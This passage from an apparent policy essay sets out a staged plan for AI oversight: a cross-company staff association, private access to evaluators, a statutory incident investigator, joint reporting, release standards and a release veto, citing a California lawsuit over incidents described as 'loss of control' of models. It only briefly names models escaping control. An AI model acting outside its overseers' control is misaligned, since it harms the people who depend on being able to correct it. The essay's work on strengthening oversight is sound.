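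1. **A staff association across companies.** It needs lawyers, a fund for members who lose their jobs and a list of people willing to serve on investigations. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff could grow into one. This step depends on none of the others.
2. **A right to talk to evaluators and regulators in private.** Companies could grant it at once, and legislators should then make it law. It can begin before any union wins recognition.
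3. **An investigator with legal powers.** Congress would have to create it and require companies to report serious incidents, including loss of control of a model that injures nobody. Staff can join its inquiries as a party only if the association exists, and witnesses will say more if they already have the right to speak.
4. **A joint reporting programme.** The company, the staff and an outside body would read the reports together. It depends on all three earlier steps, because otherwise no one could sign for the staff, protect those who report or investigate the worst cases.
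5. **Minimum standards for testing and release.** These should draw on what the investigations and reports reveal.
6. **A release officer with a veto, and a right for staff to refuse work that breaks the standards.** Both need a standard to point to.

Union recognition can proceed alongside these steps. It would help most with the joint programme and the right to refuse, because a recognised union can write both into a contract. Britain is the most likely place to start. From January, employers there must tell staff of their right to join a union, according to UA.News.

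The plan is most likely to stall over the investigator, since creating one requires Congress. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit is a poor substitute for an investigator because, although a court can make OpenAI hand over documents, engineers who fear liability have good reason to say as little as possible. Until Congress acts, a state could require companies to admit evaluators that the state chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, so at least his company would find it awkward to object.

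This order also leaves the strongest safeguards until last, when the models may be most dangerous. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei has called for stronger measures sooner, including mandatory tests by outsiders and a government agency, like the FAA, that could block a model. But nobody yet knows how to write a reliable test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to learn much from the results beyond the particular settings of a test.

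But legislators could adopt a few crude standards without waiting for better science. For example, they could require that evaluators get six weeks with every major model. They wouldn't have to agree on how dangerous a model is, and an employee could tell whether her manager had broken the rule by looking at a calendar. The 85-hour limit on pilots' flying time was also crude, because it ignored whether a pilot had slept well or flown through storms, but any pilot with a logbook could check it.
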